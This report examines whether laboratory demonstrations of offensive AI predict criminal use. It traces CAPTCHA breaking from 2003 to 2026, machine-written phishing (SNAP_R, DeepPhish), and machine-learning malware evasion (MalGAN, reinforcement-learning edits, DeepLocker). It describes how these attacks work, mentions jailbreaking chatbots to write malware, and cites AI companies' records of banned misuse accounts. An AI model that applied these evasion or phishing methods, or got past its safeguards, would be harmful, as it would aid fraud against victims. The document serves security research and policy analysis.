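# Do laboratory demonstrations of offensive AI predict real-world criminal adoption?

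## What counts as a demonstration, a first use and widespread use

Offensive AI is the use of artificial intelligence to harm someone, for example by breaking into a computer, guessing a password or tricking a person into sending money. Since the early 2000s, researchers have built such attacks in the laboratory to test how well they work. Their programs have written fraudulent emails, imitated people's voices, broken into test networks and solved the puzzles websites use to block bots. Criminals have so far adopted only some of these techniques.

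AI companies and governments act on laboratory results, so it matters whether those results predict crime. Before releasing a model, a company often runs capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, to judge how dangerous it is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Applying the same reasoning to fraud and hacking assumes that a strong test result means more crime later.

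Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, doubt that assumption. They study the online communities where people trade criminal tools, and they call laboratory experiments with AI models a poor guide to what those communities adopt. A well-funded laboratory can do things that an ordinary criminal cannot, and a technique that works may still not increase a criminal's income. They draw a comparison with Rowhammer, an attack that researchers know well but criminals hardly use. It corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading the same cells.

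### The terms

Phishing is pretending to be a legitimate company in unsolicited emails, texts or calls that ask for passwords, money or personal details. A CAPTCHA is a test, such as a row of distorted letters, that a website uses to tell people from programs. Malware is software that damages a computer or takes control of it, and ransomware is malware that locks a system until the owner pays. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and writes text or computer code on request. ChatGPT is a product built around a language model.

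An agent is a language model that can operate other software. Hughes and colleagues explain that the model writes an instruction such as "read this file", a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the two repeat this until the task is done.

Offensive AI is easy to confuse with attacks on AI systems, which *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) calls adversarial AI. A spammer who misspells words to get past an AI filter is attacking an AI system, and doesn't need AI to do it. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to draft emails is using AI to attack a person. Sometimes one attack involves both, as when a criminal bypasses a chatbot's safety rules, known as jailbreaking, and then uses it to write malware. Only offensive AI counts towards criminal adoption, but jailbreaking matters as a step towards it.

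A *demonstration* is a published result showing that an AI system can carry out or help with a harmful act under test conditions. The *first documented use* is the earliest credible report of criminals using the technique against real victims. Criminals may well have started earlier, so this date can be late. *Routine use* means that many unconnected criminals use the technique as an ordinary part of their work, and that more than one kind of record shows it. The *lag* is the time from the demonstration to either first documented use or routine use. The *gap* is the difference between a technique's effect in the laboratory and its effect or prevalence in real crime. A report of state hackers using a technique does not end the lag, because a spy agency has money, staff and patience that a fraud gang lacks.

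First use and routine use are different points on the S-shaped curve that sociologists use to describe how new practices spread. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) takes the curve from Everett Rogers's theory of diffusion. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Rogers called the first 2.5% of users innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters and the next 34% the early majority. The first documented use is normally by an innovator, and routine use begins somewhere on the steep part of the curve. Nobody knows how many cybercriminals there are, so nobody can place AI on the curve by calculating the percentage who use it.

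### Four things a demonstration might predict

We might use a demonstration to predict whether criminals will adopt a technique, when, how widely, and with what harm. A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about another. If a single gang picks up a technique within months and thousands of others ignore it, a forecaster who expected quick adoption and a crime wave was right only about the speed. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about striking case studies, which may record someone experimenting with a new tool that never causes harm at scale.

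Wide use need not mean much harm either. Criminals already have substitutes, which are cheaper or more familiar ways of doing the same job without AI, such as paid workers or ready-made scripts. The harm AI adds depends on its uplift, which is how much it increases a criminal's success, speed or scale beyond what the substitute already gives. Uplift can be zero or negative. Hughes and colleagues point out that the new technology may cost more than the old scripts, which criminals have already fitted into their business.

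Each prediction also needs its own evidence. One well-confirmed case shows that criminals have used a technique, and their first use can be no later than the date of that case. Measuring how widely they use it requires a total to divide by, such as all phishing emails sent in a year. Measuring harm requires knowing what the same criminals would have achieved without AI, which is the hardest to find out. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI has so far mostly sped up or scaled existing kinds of cyberattack, but they leave open whether it has increased the overall number or severity of attacks.

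### The records

Researchers infer criminal use of AI from records that victims, police, companies and criminals produce for other reasons, because nobody counts it directly.

**Victim complaints** cover the ordinary losses that no security firm investigates. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is based on 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of almost $20.9 billion. Most victims never file a complaint. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) compares the FBI's total with the far larger sum in its title. Many people stay silent out of embarrassment, and companies have reputations to protect. The FBI also warns that some ransomware victims report no loss figure, which makes the total artificially low. The bureau's "AI Related" label means only that a complaint mentions AI, and the comparison tables have no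 figures for it before 2025, so they can't yet show a trend.

**Court and police cases** provide the strongest proof that a particular person used a particular tool. Investigators can seize computers, chat logs and payment records, and the defence can contest what they find. But cases reach court long after the crime, and only when police can identify and arrest someone. A fraud charge doesn't depend on which program wrote the letter, so prosecutors often have little reason to establish that AI was involved. On the other hand, police and prosecutors may gain some attention by stressing a new technology. Defendants have reason to keep quiet about methods that nobody has discovered.

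**Incident response** is the work of specialists whom an organisation calls in after a break-in. They examine the affected machines directly, so their evidence is much better than a victim's impression. *M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In it, Kutscher (2026) does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. This finding deserves some weight because Mandiant sells protection against new threats and would profit from the opposite one.

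Mandiant's view is still partial. Its clients are organisations that can afford the service, and its investigators can only examine the evidence an intruder left behind. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that the firm's figures on how attackers got in cover only the investigations that could identify a route. Often the evidence no longer exists, because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, while Kutscher describes intrusions with one espionage tool that lasted nearly 400 days. Investigators also cannot see whether an attacker used a chatbot to plan the break-in, because that happens on another computer.

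**AI companies' reports on banned accounts** give the most direct evidence of misuse, because the company can read the requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, 67.3% of these accounts were used to write malware. The figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it is a poor estimate of the share among criminals in general. Mishcon de Reya adds that skilled attackers may choose other providers, or models they can run themselves, to avoid such monitoring. Anthropic wrote in an August 2025 report that its cases probably reflect patterns across all leading models, but Anthropic cannot establish this from its own logs.

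A ban also proves only that someone attempted misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in which people tried to use Claude for malicious ends, and the company may never learn what happened to the output. Anthropic has an incentive to publish cases because they advertise its vigilance and, less directly, the power of its product, but publishing too many would suggest that the product is dangerous. Outsiders can rarely check the reports because, as Hughes and colleagues observe, AI companies and security vendors generally keep the underlying data to themselves.

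**Security vendors' reports** draw on attacks against large numbers of customers and are often the first to describe new malware. The industry calls these reports, along with those from AI companies and government agencies, threat intelligence. Vendors also sell protection against the threats they report, and Hughes and colleagues see clear incentives to present a small experiment as a major phenomenon. Dupont and colleagues describe a long habit of marketing through fear. They also show that others exaggerate, citing a report from the MIT Sloan School of Management which claimed that 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled. Experienced security professionals quickly debunked it.

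**Underground forums** provide dated records of what criminals ask, sell and complain about. Hughes and colleagues use a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages spanning over 15 years, which is long enough to compare AI with earlier trends. However, posts about AI don't prove that criminals use it. Sellers of "dark AI", chatbots that they advertise as free of safeguards, have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Dupont and colleagues add that some posts come from undercover analysts who must write regularly to keep their cover, and that skilled criminals may hold back whatever gives them an advantage. Forum members can therefore discuss AI often even if few of them use it, or rarely mention a method that works.

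### Why counts can err in both directions

A finished email does not show whether a person or an AI wrote it. In studies that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, and mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Victims who cannot tell will not mention AI in a complaint. Detection software does not make up for these missing reports, since tools for detecting deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) perform about 50% worse on real examples than on the standard test sets.

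It is just as easy to overcount criminal use of AI. A complaint about a fake investment site that promises profits from "AI trading" contains a reference to AI, even if the criminals used none. Child-protection data have a similar weakness. The US hotline for child sexual exploitation received more than 400,000 reports with a link to generative AI in 2025, up from 4,700 in 2023. But EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) cautions that many of them do not show what part AI played, and that the number of reports is not the number of separate victims.

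Complaint figures are easy to overinterpret. Reported losses in investment complaints that mentioned AI came to $632 million in 2025, out of more than $8 billion for all investment fraud. The FBI treats the difference as proof that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the figures would look the same if most of the remaining scammers had used no AI. Bengio and colleagues note that a rise in recorded attacks could likewise reflect either help from AI or better detection. Evidence of routine use must therefore come from more than one kind of record. Complaint files and criminal forums have different faults, so if both indicate routine use, those faults are less likely to explain the result.

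### Measuring the lag

Suppose that in January 2018 researchers publish a program that forges signatures on cheques. It needs expensive equipment and an expert to run it. In January 2021 someone releases a free version for ordinary laptops, and in July 2021 a bank confirms the first fraud committed with the program. By January 2024 banks and police have identified ten unconnected groups using it. In December 2026 the program still accounts for only 2% of cheque fraud.

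| End point | Lag from the research paper | Lag from the free version |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed fraud | 3 years 6 months | 6 months |
| Ten unconnected groups | 6 years | 3 years |
| 5% of all cheque fraud | Over 8 years 10 months, not yet reached | Over 5 years 10 months, not yet reached |

The lag is six months or six years, and nobody has disputed a single fact.

In real cases too, the start date depends on what counts as AI. Schröer and colleagues date the first work on offensive AI to a 2008 paper on breaking CAPTCHAs with machine learning, but counting older image-recognition programs as AI moves the start back to the early 2000s. The choice of end point can matter as much. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the underground forum Dread, sorted fraud discussions by stage. AI vocabulary appeared in discussions of tools and techniques before ChatGPT's release in November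 2022. It first appeared in discussions of carrying out the fraud 18 months after that release, and in discussions of extracting the proceeds 27 months after it. These are dates of mentions, and the dates of actual use may differ.

The bottom row of the table has no lag yet. Statisticians call such an observation censored because the waiting time exceeds the period of observation by an unknown amount. Entering the lag as zero would make the slowest case look like the fastest. Leaving the row out would make the average lag too short, because only the techniques that criminals adopted quickly would remain. Writing "never" would be premature. Nine months without adoption is hardly evidence that criminals have little use for a technique, but nearly nine years is fair evidence.

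## CAPTCHA breaking, 2003 to 2026

CAPTCHA breaking has the longest record of any offensive use of AI. Researchers published the first well-known attack in 2003, and spammers and fraudsters have wanted a way past the puzzles for about as long. Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop programs from opening accounts, posting adverts and testing stolen passwords in bulk. The alternative to software is to pay people to solve the puzzles, which anyone can do at a public price. Such prices are rare in crime, and this one shows how cheap software had to become before it was worth using.

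### Reading distorted letters

Most early CAPTCHAs showed a short string of warped letters and digits. A solving program first segmented the image, cutting it into pieces with one character in each, and then compared each piece with examples of known characters. Segmentation was the hard part, and *The End is Nigh*, by Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, treats it as well established that a text CAPTCHA is only as strong as it is hard to segment. Designers therefore pushed the letters together, drew lines across them and added noisy backgrounds.

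In 2003, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, published an attack that matched the outlines of letters and whole words against the CAPTCHA image. It read 92% of images from EZ-Gimpy, a one-word puzzle that Yahoo used, and 33% from Gimpy, which requires three words from an overlapping jumble. In 2011, Elie Bursztein and two colleagues at Stanford tested 15 CAPTCHA designs from popular websites and found 13 of them vulnerable.

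The Stanford group counted a design as broken if a program could solve 1% of its puzzles, reasoning that a bot can try again with almost no effort. But *Re: CAPTCHAs*, a 2010 study of the CAPTCHA-solving business by Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, reports that many forums block an internet address after five to seven wrong answers. With six tries, a program that solves 1% of puzzles has about a 6% chance of getting in, while one that solves 30% has an 88% chance. A run of wrong answers is also a sign that the visitor is software. A design could therefore meet the Stanford group's definition of broken and still keep most bots out.

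Until 2014, most attacks also worked on only one design, and a small change to the puzzle could defeat them. That year, Bursztein and colleagues published a program meant to work across designs. It considered many possible cuts at once, scored the letters each would produce and kept the best combination. Without any adjustment between designs, it solved 33% of puzzles from reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used CAPTCHA service, and 5% of Yahoo's.

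Deep learning removed the separate cutting step. A neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers to fit examples, can learn to read the whole string of characters directly from the image. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google reported in December 2013 that such a network read the hardest category of text reCAPTCHA with 99.8% accuracy. But they had trained it on millions of labelled images, which a spammer did not have.

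In *Yet Another Text Captcha Solver* (2018), Ye, Tang and colleagues made up for a shortage of training data by generating imitation CAPTCHAs. They trained one network to produce the imitations and a second to tell them from real ones, and stopped when the second could identify no more than 5% of the imitations. The first network could then generate a million practice puzzles, with known answers, in under a minute. A solver trained on these needed only 500 real examples to complete its training, whereas an earlier solver had needed 2.3 million. It took 0.05 seconds per puzzle on a desktop graphics card and met the usual academic standard for breaking a CAPTCHA on all 33 designs tested. Eleven of those designs were in use on 32 of the 50 most popular websites.

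### Image puzzles and checks on behaviour

By then Google was already moving away from text CAPTCHAs. *C-FRAME*, by Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, dates the change to 2013 and 2014, when Google introduced what they call behavioural CAPTCHAs. A script on the page records signals such as mouse movements, and Google combines them with what it knows about the browser. A visitor who looks human only has to tick a box, while others get a puzzle, such as picking out the photographs in a grid that show a given object.

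Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis attacked both parts of this system in *I Am Robot* (2016). For the puzzles, their program sent each photograph to image-labelling services and chose the pictures whose labels best matched the sample. It solved 70.78% of reCAPTCHA's image challenges, at 19 seconds each, and 83.5% of Facebook's. A version that ran entirely on an ordinary computer solved 41.57% at practically no cost. The researchers also paid a human solving service to do the same work, and its accuracy and speed were comparable to their system's.

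Sivakorn and colleagues also found that Google's check on visitors relied heavily on its own tracking cookies, the small files that identify a returning browser. A nine-day-old cookie was enough to get the checkbox, even with no browsing history. Their program created such cookies in bulk and could tick 52,000 to 60,000 checkboxes a day from a single internet address. They told Google, which changed both the check and the puzzles. Their success rates therefore describe a version of reCAPTCHA that was no longer in use by the time criminals could read about it.

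In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich reported solving 100% of the image puzzles with an adapted version of a freely available image-recognition model. Earlier work had solved 68% to 71%. Their program needed about as many puzzles as a person did before Google let it through. They also found that Google's decision depended heavily on cookies and browsing history, so an attacker has to do more than solve the puzzles.

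### The price of a person

Criminals adopted CAPTCHA-breaking software early. Xrumer, a program for posting spam on web forums, went on sale in 2006. Motoyama and colleagues bought a copy for $540 and confirmed that version 5.0, from October 2008, could read the standard CAPTCHAs of four major forum packages. On most of the puzzles it supported, it was always right and took a second or less. If older character recognition counts as AI, the lag from Mori and Malik's demonstration to the first documented use was at most five years, and spammers may well have started sooner.

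But the forum packages changed their puzzles, and by 2010 Xrumer could read the standard CAPTCHA of only one major package. In August 2009, Xrumer's author had added a connection to services that pass each puzzle to a paid worker. Motoyama and colleagues explain that software lost because the attacker has to recognise new puzzles that the website produces. In most contests between attackers and defenders, such as the one over spam filters, the attacker only has to produce something new, which the defender must then recognise.

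The researchers saw one reCAPTCHA solver go out of date soon after it became public on 15 December 2009. It read only 18% of the puzzles then in use, while people read 75% to 90%. By 24 January 2010, 40 days later, Google had a new version of reCAPTCHA, and nobody had updated the solver to match. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried software and given up because new solvers stopped working too quickly, calling it "a big waste of time."

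A spammer's program sent the CAPTCHA image to a commercial solving service, a worker there typed the answer, and the program entered it on the website. Motoyama and colleagues tested eight such services for up to four months with puzzles from popular websites. Answers typically came back in 14 seconds, and nearly all the services were right 86% to 89% of the time.

Competition pushed prices down fast. In 2007 workers could earn $10 for every 1,000 puzzles. By mid-2008 a typical offer was $1.50, and by 2010 it was $0.75, with some workers accepting $0.50. Recruiting had moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Customers commonly paid $2 per 1,000 and sometimes only $1. Krebs on Security (January 2012) concluded that CAPTCHAs could not prevent automated account creation as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. Pay was still low when the security company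 F5 later signed up to work for 2Captcha, a large solving service. *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA* put it at about $0.0004 per puzzle, or $1.92 for solving 4,800 puzzles in an eight-hour day.

### When software became cheaper

A solving service that is considering software has to compare its cost with that of human labour. Motoyama and colleagues suppose that a software solver for a new CAPTCHA design costs $10,000 to build and gets 30% of puzzles right. A worker's correct answer costs $0.0005, so the software has to supply 20 million correct answers to pay for itself, which takes about 67 million attempts.

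The same calculation gives a very different result for a solver like the one Ye and colleagues built. They did not publish a price, so the table uses an assumed cost of $500 for skilled time and computing. The 50% accuracy is also an assumption. The time per attempt in the 2010 column comes from the faster setting of the reCAPTCHA solver that Motoyama and colleagues tested.

| | Solver of 2010 | Solver of 2018 |
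|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $10,000 (assumed) | $500 (assumed) |
| Correct answers needed to match labour at $0.50 per 1,000 | 20 million | 1 million |
| Accuracy | 30% | 50% (assumed) |
| Attempts needed | 67 million | 2 million |
| Time per attempt | 12 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Total time on one machine | 25 years | 28 hours |

The operator of the 2010 solver would have needed more than 230 computers running day and night to finish within the 40 days before Google's new puzzles appeared. The 2018 solver could earn back its cost in little more than a day, long before a website was likely to notice and react. If the website changed its puzzles, the spammer would need a few days to collect 500 new examples and retrain the solver. The spammer could buy the answers to those examples from a human solving service for about a dollar.

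The table leaves out the cost of electricity and of the internet addresses a bot uses up. A higher building cost would delay the break-even point, but even at $5,000 the 2018 solver would break even in less than two weeks. Software therefore became the cheaper way to read text CAPTCHAs between 2010 and 2018, probably in the second half of that period.

Anyone who wanted to exploit it soon had fewer targets. In April 2018, Ye and colleagues found that most of the 50 most popular websites still used text CAPTCHAs. By 2023, less than 12% of the top websites with CAPTCHAs used the text kind, according to figures that Nguyen and colleagues cite. Other researchers had tried to protect text CAPTCHAs by making small changes to the image that mislead a neural network. *Text Captcha Is Dead?* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2020) points out that some of these defences work only if the website already knows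 which solver the attacker uses.

### The Shaoxing case

At least one criminal business seems to have made money using software. In September 2017, police in Shaoxing, a city in eastern China, announced the arrest of 193 people from 43 groups in what they called the country's first case of crime using AI. The available account, *Shaoxing Police Crack First Case of Crime Using AI* (Wang, Cai and Lu, 2017), is a newspaper report of the police press conference. The investigation began when a person named Yu paid about 1,000 yuan after receiving a message that appeared to come from a friend.

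The report describes a chain of suppliers behind that message. One group broke into websites and stole lists of email addresses and passwords, which it sold in batches of 100,000. Others tried those passwords on more websites, because many people reuse them, and sold fraud gangs the accounts they got into. Each login attempt could trigger a CAPTCHA, which the groups solved using Kuaia, a platform built by a hacker named Yang. He made more than 13 million yuan (roughly $2 million) from it in a year. An officer said that Kuaia used deep learning and compared it with AlphaGo, the program that had recently beaten the world's best Go players. Kuaia solved 25.9 billion CAPTCHAs in the three months before police closed it on 23 March 2017.

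That number comes to about 288 million puzzles a day. F5 calculated 4,800 a day for one worker, so Kuaia would have needed some 60,000 people working full time to solve them without software. Police arrested two suspects from the platform. If the count is even roughly right, software did most of the solving.

It is less clear whether that software used deep learning. Older character recognition could also read simple text puzzles very quickly, and a police force presenting its first AI case had a reason to emphasize the newest technology. Wang and colleagues report no technical examination of the program. The case is possibly the first documented criminal use of deep learning, but the only evidence is one police account. If that account is accurate, the first documented use came a little over three years after Goodfellow's demonstration.

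### People, software and agents since 2017

Sivakorn and colleagues suggested in 2016 that automated solvers might soon dominate the underground market, but services that used human workers were still operating in 2023. That year, Nguyen and colleagues registered as workers at two of them and recorded the jobs they were sent, without solving any. In 92 days they received 425,257 requests for 1,417 websites. More than half were for Twitter, mostly to create bot accounts. Others came from people trying to get concert tickets, visa appointments or shares of lawsuit settlements.

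The services had adapted to behavioural CAPTCHAs by making a worker's browser appear to be visiting the target website. The browser could also use the customer's internet address, so that Google saw one consistent visitor. The price was $1 to $4 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, about the same as in 2010. It would probably have fallen if software had taken over most of the market. However, the study could observe only jobs that went to people, so it cannot show how many other puzzles software was solving.

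The advertising of CAPTCHA-solving services is also unreliable evidence that they use software. Trend Micro's *Abusing Web Services Using Automated CAPTCHA-Breaking Services and Residential Proxies* found that services which looked automatic to the customer were passing the puzzles to human workers. Castle's *How we detected a CAPTCHA solver in the wild* describes solving as cheap, fast and no longer dependent on a human worker, but Castle sells bot detection, and its claim is about what attackers can do. Nobody has published a count of how many puzzles criminals solve with software and how many with people, so there is no reliable date for routine use of software.

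In April 2025, the security firm SentinelOne reported that a spam tool called AkiraBot had targeted more than 400,000 websites and posted adverts on at least 80,000 of them. AkiraBot used an OpenAI language model to write a different message for each site. To get past CAPTCHAs, it disguised its automated browser as an ordinary one and, when that failed, sent the puzzle to a commercial solving service. The spammers used new AI to write the messages, but they bought CAPTCHA answers much as Xrumer's users had in 2009.

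Agents, which can operate a browser themselves, have so far been less reliable than specialised solvers. In late 2025 Roundtable, another seller of bot detection, tested three leading models on reCAPTCHA's image puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. GPT-5 often spent so long on reasoning that the puzzle expired. Newer models probably do better, but they also have to compete on price. At $1 per million tokens (word fragments), an agent that processes 10,000 tokens to solve a puzzle costs one cent, ten times what the cheapest human service charges.

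Cheap human labour also limits how much harm a better solver can add. Castle observed a campaign that made more than 38,000 fake sign-up attempts on a gaming platform in a month. At $1 to $4 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, paying people to solve one for each attempt would have cost about $38 to $152. A free, perfect solver would have saved the attackers that much and a few seconds per account. It would save far more for criminals who need billions of answers, as the groups in Shaoxing apparently did, because even cheap workers become expensive at that volume. For ordinary spam and fake accounts, paid workers had made CAPTCHAs a minor expense by 2010, years before deep learning could solve them.

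## Machine-written phishing and AI-assisted malware in the laboratory, 2016 to 2022

Criminals can make money more directly from phishing and malware than from breaking CAPTCHAs, which usually only gets them past a sign-up page. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers showed that machine learning could help with both phishing and malware. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so they trained small models, each for a single task.

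### SNAP_R, a program that wrote phishing tweets

Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person. An attacker who knows the victim's job and interests can write a more convincing message, but the research takes time, so most phishers send the same message to everyone. *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* describes SNAP_R, a program that does both the research and the writing. Seymour and Tully, two data scientists from the security company ZeroFOX, demonstrated it in August 2016 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

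An earlier program, Honey-Phish, emailed phishers to get them to click a link. Only two responded to its 41 messages because the English was noticeably unnatural. Seymour and Tully chose Twitter instead, where people were used to short, ungrammatical posts and shortened links.

SNAP_R first chose its targets by sorting Twitter accounts into three groups, using details such as the number of followers, the age of the account and whether the owner had changed the default settings. The researchers targeted the group that looked most promising, which contained long-established accounts with many followers and job titles such as "CEO". Being selective also protected the attacker, because Twitter would soon have closed an account that sent links to everybody.

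The program then read the target's past posts and picked out the word that appeared most often, ignoring common ones such as prepositions. This word became the topic of the phishing tweet. SNAP_R had two ways of writing the rest:

- A Markov model counts which words follow which in the target's own posts and uses those counts to choose each next word. It trains in seconds and works in any language, but it considers only the current word, so its sentences often make no sense.
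- A neural network of a type called LSTM keeps track of earlier words as well. Seymour and Tully's slides for *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering* put its training at 5.5 days on more than two million tweets, using a rented computer that cost 65 cents an hour. The computing therefore cost about $86.

Finally, SNAP_R added a shortened link and put the target's username at the start of the tweet, which hid the tweet from most other users. It posted the tweet at a random minute in the hour when the target was usually most active.

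### What the clicks showed

The researchers tried SNAP_R on 90 people who had used the hashtag #cat. After two hours 17% had clicked, and after two days between 30% and 66% had. The range is wide because every link had received visits, but some visitors were programs that open links to check whether they are dangerous, as Seymour and Tully (2018) explain in *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*. The researchers counted the 30% who came through Twitter's own website as people. Another 36% came from countries where such programs were unlikely to be running, so these were probably people too.

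The range accounts only for uncertainty about who clicked. The small sample adds to it, because even if exactly 27 of the 90 visitors were human, the true rate among similar users could plausibly be between about 21% and 40%.

Seymour and Tully compared their result with click rates of 5% to 14% for mass phishing and 45% for manual spear phishing. Those figures came from other studies, mostly of email, with different victims, and not all of them measured clicks. One of the figures cited for mass phishing is Google's finding that 13.78% of users enter their login details on a phishing site, which is a much bigger mistake than clicking a link.

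A direct contest between SNAP_R and a person is more informative. In two hours, SNAP_R tweeted at 819 people and got up to 275 clicks, while the person, who pasted ready-made messages, got up to 49. The person had about 200 targets according to the slides and 129 according to the 2018 paper, so the person's click rate was about 25% or 38%, compared with 34% for SNAP_R. Tweets written for each target had no clear advantage over copied ones. SNAP_R got more clicks because it was faster and reached four to six times as many people, and Seymour and Tully say that Twitter's posting limits were its main constraint. They ran the contest without SNAP_R's timing feature, which had raised its click rate considerably.

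The links led to Google's home page, so nobody who clicked could type in a password or send money, and nobody lost anything. A criminal would have needed a convincing fake website and a way to profit from the stolen details before the victim noticed. The experiment measured only whether people clicked, and losses depend on every later step in the fraud.

The researchers released SNAP_R's code for educational use and suggested that companies test their own staff with it. They warned the Black Hat audience that criminals "would have this capability soon" because machine learning was becoming easier to use. The day after the talk, McGill University's *The New Spam* (2016) noted that there was no reason yet to think criminals had a similar system. In 2018 Seymour and Tully still expected criminals to get one "in the near future".

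### DeepPhish, a generator of web addresses

Phishers also have to get their links past software that blocks suspicious web addresses. *DeepPhish Simulating Malicious AI*, a 2018 talk by Correa Bahnsen, described how a team at the security company Cyxtera trained a neural network to invent addresses that such software would miss. The team took 1.1 million confirmed phishing addresses from a public database and picked out those that seemed to belong to two attackers. Cyxtera's detector missed 0.69% of the first attacker's addresses and 4.91% of the second's. It missed 20.90% of the new addresses that the network wrote in the first attacker's style and 36.28% of those in the second's.

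At the start, the detector missed only about seven of the first attacker's 1,009 addresses and five of the second's 102. The team had built both the attack and the only detector it was tested against. The slides report no test of whether people would click on the new addresses, some of which contained misspelled words. Correa Bahnsen nevertheless concluded from this work that "AI powered Attacks are real".

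### Disguising malware with machine learning

Antivirus software used to rely mainly on signatures, which are patterns copied from malware that analysts had already examined. Many products now also use machine learning, which can recognise new malware by its resemblance to older examples. Malware authors want to change a file just enough that it no longer looks malicious but still works.

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) presented MalGAN, a system that did the first half of this. Hu and Tan represented each program by which of 160 system functions it used, such as the one for writing to a file. One neural network, the generator, added functions to a program's list but never removed any, because removing a needed function could stop the program working. A second network learned to imitate the detector under attack from which lists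 the detector accepted. The generator was then trained against this imitation until the imitation accepted its lists.

Six kinds of detector caught between 92% and 96% of the malware in the test set before MalGAN altered it, and at most 0.2% afterward. When Hu and Tan retrained one detector on the altered examples, it caught all of them, but a retrained MalGAN brought the detection rate back to zero. They repeated this ten times with the same outcome.

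But MalGAN altered only the lists, and Hu and Tan did not turn them back into working programs. They tested it on six detectors they had built themselves instead of commercial antivirus software, and they assumed that the attacker knows which functions the detector looks at. A criminal who downloaded MalGAN in 2017 would still have had to work out how to produce a usable file.

*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a program trained to edit real malicious Windows files so that a malware detector would accept them. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns from the rewards it receives. The program could make up to ten small edits to each file, such as renaming a section, adding unused data at the end or compressing the file. It received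 a reward of 10 if the detector accepted the result and nothing if it did not.

The researchers also tested edits chosen at random, a comparison that few other demonstrations include. They set aside 200 files of each type of malware that the program had not seen in training. They then submitted altered files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus products.

| Type of malware | Evaded the detector, learned edits | Evaded the detector, random edits | Products detecting it (of 65), before and after learned edits | Products detecting it (of 65), before and after random edits |
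|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed malware | 24% | 23% | 54 → 26 | 54 → 16 |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% | 52.5 → 16.5 | 44.5 → 9.5 |
| Virut (a virus) | 10% | 9% | 57 → 25 | 56.5 → 20 |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% | 49 → 18 | 49 → 21 |

Learned edits did better than random ones by one to three percentage points, or at most about six files in 200. Against the products on VirusTotal, the two worked about equally well. For three of the four types, the most successful edit was compressing the file with UPX, a widely available tool. Malware authors had been packing their files since the 1990s, so they already had a free method that worked nearly as well. The learned edits could also break the malware, and only eight of the ten altered files that Anderson and colleagues checked ran properly.

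The team published its code so that others could improve on it, and later programs did much better. *MERLIN* (2022) describes a reinforcement-learning system that evaded a well-known commercial antivirus product 70% of the time, compared with 30% for an older learning method. The system also evaded Ember, a machine-learning detector, 74.2% of the time. Laboratory results were therefore still improving at the end of this period.

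### DeepLocker, malware that recognises its victim

Some malware attacks only a chosen target. It checks the username or the type of machine, for example, and does nothing if it doesn't match. An analyst who finds the file can usually read those checks and learn who the target was. In August 2018, IBM researchers demonstrated DeepLocker, which hides the check inside a neural network (IBM, 2018).

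Researchers hid an encrypted copy of the WannaCry ransomware inside a working video-conferencing application. The application passed camera images to a neural network trained to recognise one person's face. When the network recognised that face, it produced the key that decrypted the ransomware, which then ran. For anyone else, it produced no usable key and the application behaved normally. An analyst who opened the file would find a very large set of numbers with no readable description of the target, and could not decrypt the ransomware to see what it did.

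DeepLocker still has to decrypt its payload on the victim's computer. *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a report by the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI and the European Union's police agency Europol, points out that the ordinary defences against running malware would apply at that moment. These defences would be harder to prepare, because analysts could not have studied the payload beforehand.

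IBM did not report how often the attack would succeed, and few criminals seem likely to want it. A ransomware gang earns more by locking more computers, whereas DeepLocker is designed to attack only one. That would suit a spy agency better. SecurityWeek's *IBM Researchers Describe "DeepLocker" as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology* reports that IBM declined to say whether any state was already using the technique. Criminals also had simpler ways to hinder analysts. IBM cites a 2018 study in which 98% of malware samples used some method of evasion.

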